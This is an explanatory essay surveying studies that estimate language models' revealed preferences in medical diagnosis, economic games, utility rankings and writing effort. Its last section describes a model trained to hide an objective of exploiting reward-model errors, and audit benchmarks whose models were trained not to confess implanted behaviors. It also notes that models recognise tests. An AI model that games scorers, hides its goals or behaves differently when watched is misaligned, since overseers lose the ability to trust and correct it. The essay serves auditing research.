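Language models are in one respect easier to study than the planners at a chemical plant, because researchers can give a model thousands of choices and change one detail at a time. They can also ask the model what its priorities are and compare its answer with its revealed preferences, the trade-offs its choices imply.

### The cost of a missed diagnosis

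In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues estimated how language models weigh different medical errors. They described patients to each model and let it diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants.

A model's decision depends on the probabilities it assigns as well as the weight it gives each kind of error. It may diagnose heart disease because it assigns the disease a high probability, or because it gives a missed case so much weight that a low probability is enough. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers asked the model in a separate conversation how probable the disease was. They then looked for the weights that best explained its decisions, given those probabilities.

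Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and a deferral costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is *p*, the expected costs are

1 − *p* for diagnosing the illness,

4*p* for ruling it out, and

0.5 for deferring.

The expected penalty is lowest if the model rules out the illness when *p* is below 12.5%, diagnoses it when *p* is above 50%, and defers in between. An observer who knew the model's probabilities could infer the relative penalties from these two switching points. A switch at 50% means that the penalty for a deferral is half that for a false alarm, and a switch at 12.5% means that the penalty for a missed illness is eight times that for a deferral.

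Real decisions don't switch so sharply, so the researchers used a logit model, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−expected cost). They chose the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. When the probability of illness is 40%, the costs above predict a deferral 45% of the time. If all three costs were ten times as large, they would predict one 73% of the time. Scaling up all the costs has the same effect as reducing the randomness, so only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

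The table shows how often each model chose the action with the lowest expected cost, first using the costs the model reported and then using the fitted ones. For the last column, the researchers told the model the true probability and refitted the costs.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
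| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |

The models' reports were poor guides to their decisions, but the comparison favors the fitted costs, which the researchers chose to match those same decisions. The researchers also asked what the relative costs "should be" in a tool for doctors, not what costs the model's own decisions implied, so a model could answer honestly and still make decisions that imply different costs.

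Fitted costs can also match a model's decisions well without revealing much about its priorities. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which a deferral cost close to zero is enough to explain. This may be why, for diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its reported costs matched none. An overseer would learn that the model usually defers, but hardly anything about how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

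### When a fact changes the apparent costs

Telling the models the true probability changed their fitted costs. If a model combined separate beliefs and costs, this information would correct its beliefs and leave its costs unchanged. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to the cost of a mistake. Giving a model its own earlier estimate, produced from the same patient description, had the same effect.

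One possible reason is that a number in the prompt makes the task look like a calculation. Another is that the models don't fully use the probabilities they report unless the prompt includes them. In either case, the fitted costs describe how a model responds to one kind of prompt, and an overseer can't assume they will hold for another.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the fitted costs could predict the effect of an instruction. They told each model to use certain costs and measured how much this reduced the total cost of its decisions, calculated from which patients were actually ill. They predicted the reduction by assuming that the model would adopt the new costs exactly and keep its beliefs. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, so the predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation in the actual reductions.

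When the researchers replaced the instructed costs with costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91. This second figure can only be calculated after seeing those decisions, so it isn't a forecast. It suggests that the forecast went wrong mainly because the models adopted the instructed costs imperfectly. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted cost ratios moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings.

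The researchers could not forecast what would happen when a model learned the true probability. When they assumed that its costs would stay the same, the correlation between their forecasts and the results was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 only when they refitted the costs afterward.

Random errors in the reported probabilities don't explain these results. When the researchers added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10%, the fitted cost ratios typically changed by no more than 2.5%. A consistent error would distort the ratios more. If a model reported a 30% chance of illness but acted as if the chance were 60%, the fitted ratio would overstate how much weight the model gives to missing the illness.

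Andrews describes a test that can detect some bad probabilities without any medical data. For example, a model that puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50% would pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns $1. He also describes a stricter test of whether one set of beliefs and one objective could explain a series of investment choices, but nobody appears to have run it on language models.

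### Fairness that depends on the wording

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had language models play the dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. The player divides a sum of money with someone who cannot refuse the offer, so a selfish player would keep everything. Most of the models offered close to half.

Economists often explain such generosity as a dislike of inequality. Suppose a player keeps a share *k* of the money, where *k* is at least half, and has the objective

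*k* − *β*(2*k* − 1).

The term in brackets is the gap between the two shares, and *β* is the weight on it. Keeping one more percentage point widens the gap by two points, so the player splits equally if *β* is above ½ and keeps everything if it is below. So an equal split shows only that *β* is at least ½. Using a method that allows for some randomness in the choices, Cook and colleagues estimated that the models' choices showed a stronger aversion to inequality than people's choices typically do in experiments.

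But the models became more selfish when the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange. Switching from the first person to the third also changed their choices. An agent that cared only about the amounts would have chosen the same split each time. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes recognized a well-known experiment and referred to the research on it. This suggests that they may have chosen some of the equal splits because they had learned to expect them in that experiment.

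The researchers also had the models accept or reject a series of job offers, to estimate how much the models valued future income. These choices were harder to explain with a single objective, and the estimated preferences were more fragile.

Shopping choices also depend on context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. An estimate of a model's preferences from one context may therefore be far off in another. This doesn't show that the models have no preferences, since people respond to similar cues.

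In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers about general principles with their choices in specific scenarios. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve into one person to avoid five. The rate at which GPT-4.1 followed a principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general questions and the scenarios. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average difference was 36 points.

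Not all of these differences are contradictions, because a model's answer about people in general need not match the choice it makes in character. For example, one general question was whether people value looks over money in a partner, but in the matching scenario the model played a man choosing between two women.

Models can be very consistent when the format stays the same. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Yiting Chen and three co-authors, in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its average score on the efficiency index, where 1 is perfect consistency, was above 0.997. Andrews proposes a much harder test that would also vary the wording and count different answers to the same problem as violations.

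### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the widest-ranging attempt to estimate what language models value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. Each model answered each question 20 times, half the time with the options in reverse order.

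The researchers gave every outcome a utility with an average *μ* and a spread *σ*. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 92% of the time. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of choices that the researchers had left out of the fit. For a program that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%.

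Fitted utilities also imply exchange rates, such as the value of task A relative to task B. If a model is equally likely to choose saving one person from one country and saving five from another, its choices imply that a life in the first country is worth five times as much as a life in the second. Models deny ranking the lives of different groups when asked directly, but the rates Mazeika and colleagues calculated favored some populations over others.

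The researchers take the good fit as evidence that language models have coherent values, and that these become more coherent as models grow. Other results in the paper support this interpretation. Larger models contradicted themselves less, and they more often picked the option with the highest fitted utility when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, picked that option only 36.6% of the time.

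In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) put this conclusion to a harder test. In the two-task problem, raising the value of A never makes the agent do less of it. Similarly, a model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improves. To check this, they took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes.

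On average, the models met this condition in only 59.5% of cases. But when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time. A model could therefore prefer an improved outcome to the original, and the original to some alternative, yet prefer the alternative to the improved outcome.

The condition is strict, because one different answer in 20 can break it. The version's place in the order still helped predict choices left out of the fit, so the models' preferences were roughly ordered, with many small reversals. They were most orderly on questions about saving lives and least orderly on personal freedom and religion.

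Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from model size. GPT-5.4 with reasoning on passed 58.6% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3%. Reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 they tested.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

People often work harder for outcomes they want more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They used the same method as Mazeika and colleagues to rank outcomes by each of seven models' preferences, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. Each model then entered writing competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won.

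The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The table shows how often the entry written under the first condition won, with ties excluded.

| Difference between the prompts | Wins for the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
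| Instruction to make a maximum effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote, and the 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6% is consistent with at most a small effect. The models were able to write better, since they did so when told to try harder. Larger gaps in preference didn't help, nor did letting the models reason first on the essay task.

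A reader of Christopher Ackerman's blog post about the work, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes, presented in the same way, did change the quality of the writing, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is a good reply, but models may have learned to react to harmful requests whether or not they believe the requests are real.

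The post goes too far in concluding that misaligned preferences found by paired choices are likely not a safety concern. A model with a biased preference can do harm without making any extra effort, for instance when someone asks it which charity to support. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

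Preferences may therefore affect what a model chooses, even if they don't affect how well it then does the task. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for various tasks. Later, in separate conversations, they picked one of two tasks and carried it out, and they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. Ackerman suggests that such ratings may only reflect how well the model expects to do.

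### From one setting to another

If a model had a stable objective, researchers could estimate it in one setting and use it to predict choices in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* with three models of about 30 billion parameters each. The models played three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. In one, two players draw on a shared resource that can run out.

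The fitted objective had weights for the environment, the model's own payoff, the other player's payoff and the gap between the two payoffs. The method also allowed for the model planning only one step ahead, repeating the last move or making random errors, so that it would not treat every mistake as a preference. Because the researchers told the model what rule the other player followed, they didn't have to guess the model's beliefs about that player.

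A statistical model fitted to choices in one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences estimated from a separate set of 15 choice tests, ten established and five designed by the researchers, did not consistently help. The predictions across games are the best evidence here for something more general than a habit tied to one prompt, but the researchers' instructions could also explain them. In most of the runs, the language model had been told to adopt certain priorities, such as caring about the environment, and following the same instruction in all three games would make it appear to have a stable objective.

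In these studies, fitted objectives mostly describe local trade-offs, which can predict a model's choices well while the format stays the same. A stable objective should also stay the same when a change of wording doesn't affect the outcomes, but in the dictator game the models' apparent preferences changed with the wording.

The results may differ for the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, because none of these studies tested them. Yamin and colleagues used GPT-5, and the Federal Reserve study used mostly small models that anyone can download. Ajayi and colleagues came closest with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but newer models have replaced both. Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more consistent, so newer models may be more consistent still. But newer models also identify situations as possible tests more often, as described earlier, so their choices in an experiment may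 be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

### Looking for an objective that someone planted

These experiments had no correct answer to check the fitted objective against. In 2025 Anthropic made such a check possible by training a language model to have a hidden objective. The model tried to get high scores from the scoring models used in training, including by exploiting their supposed errors. For example, it had learned that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong.

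Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data discovered the objective. They searched the training data, studied the model's internal activations and tried to make it reveal the objective in conversation. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't discover the objective.

Choice data alone would probably not have been enough to find the cause of the model's habits. A test with pairs of recipes could have revealed the preference for chocolate, but only if someone had thought to include chocolate. The model also had dozens of other habits with the same cause, and a fitted utility function would have represented them as separate preferences. The teams needed evidence about what the model had learned about how it was scored.

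However, black-box tools, which need only a model's responses, sometimes help more than access to its weights. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviors, and they trained some of the models not to confess. An AI agent that investigated these models did best with black-box tools, and the most effective of those used other language models to write many different prompts. A paired-choice test uses only one format, so it would miss behaviors that appear only in other kinds of conversation.

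Models were easier to audit when researchers had implanted a behavior through synthetic documents than when they had used demonstrations. Tools that can find a planted objective therefore may not find one that arose by accident.
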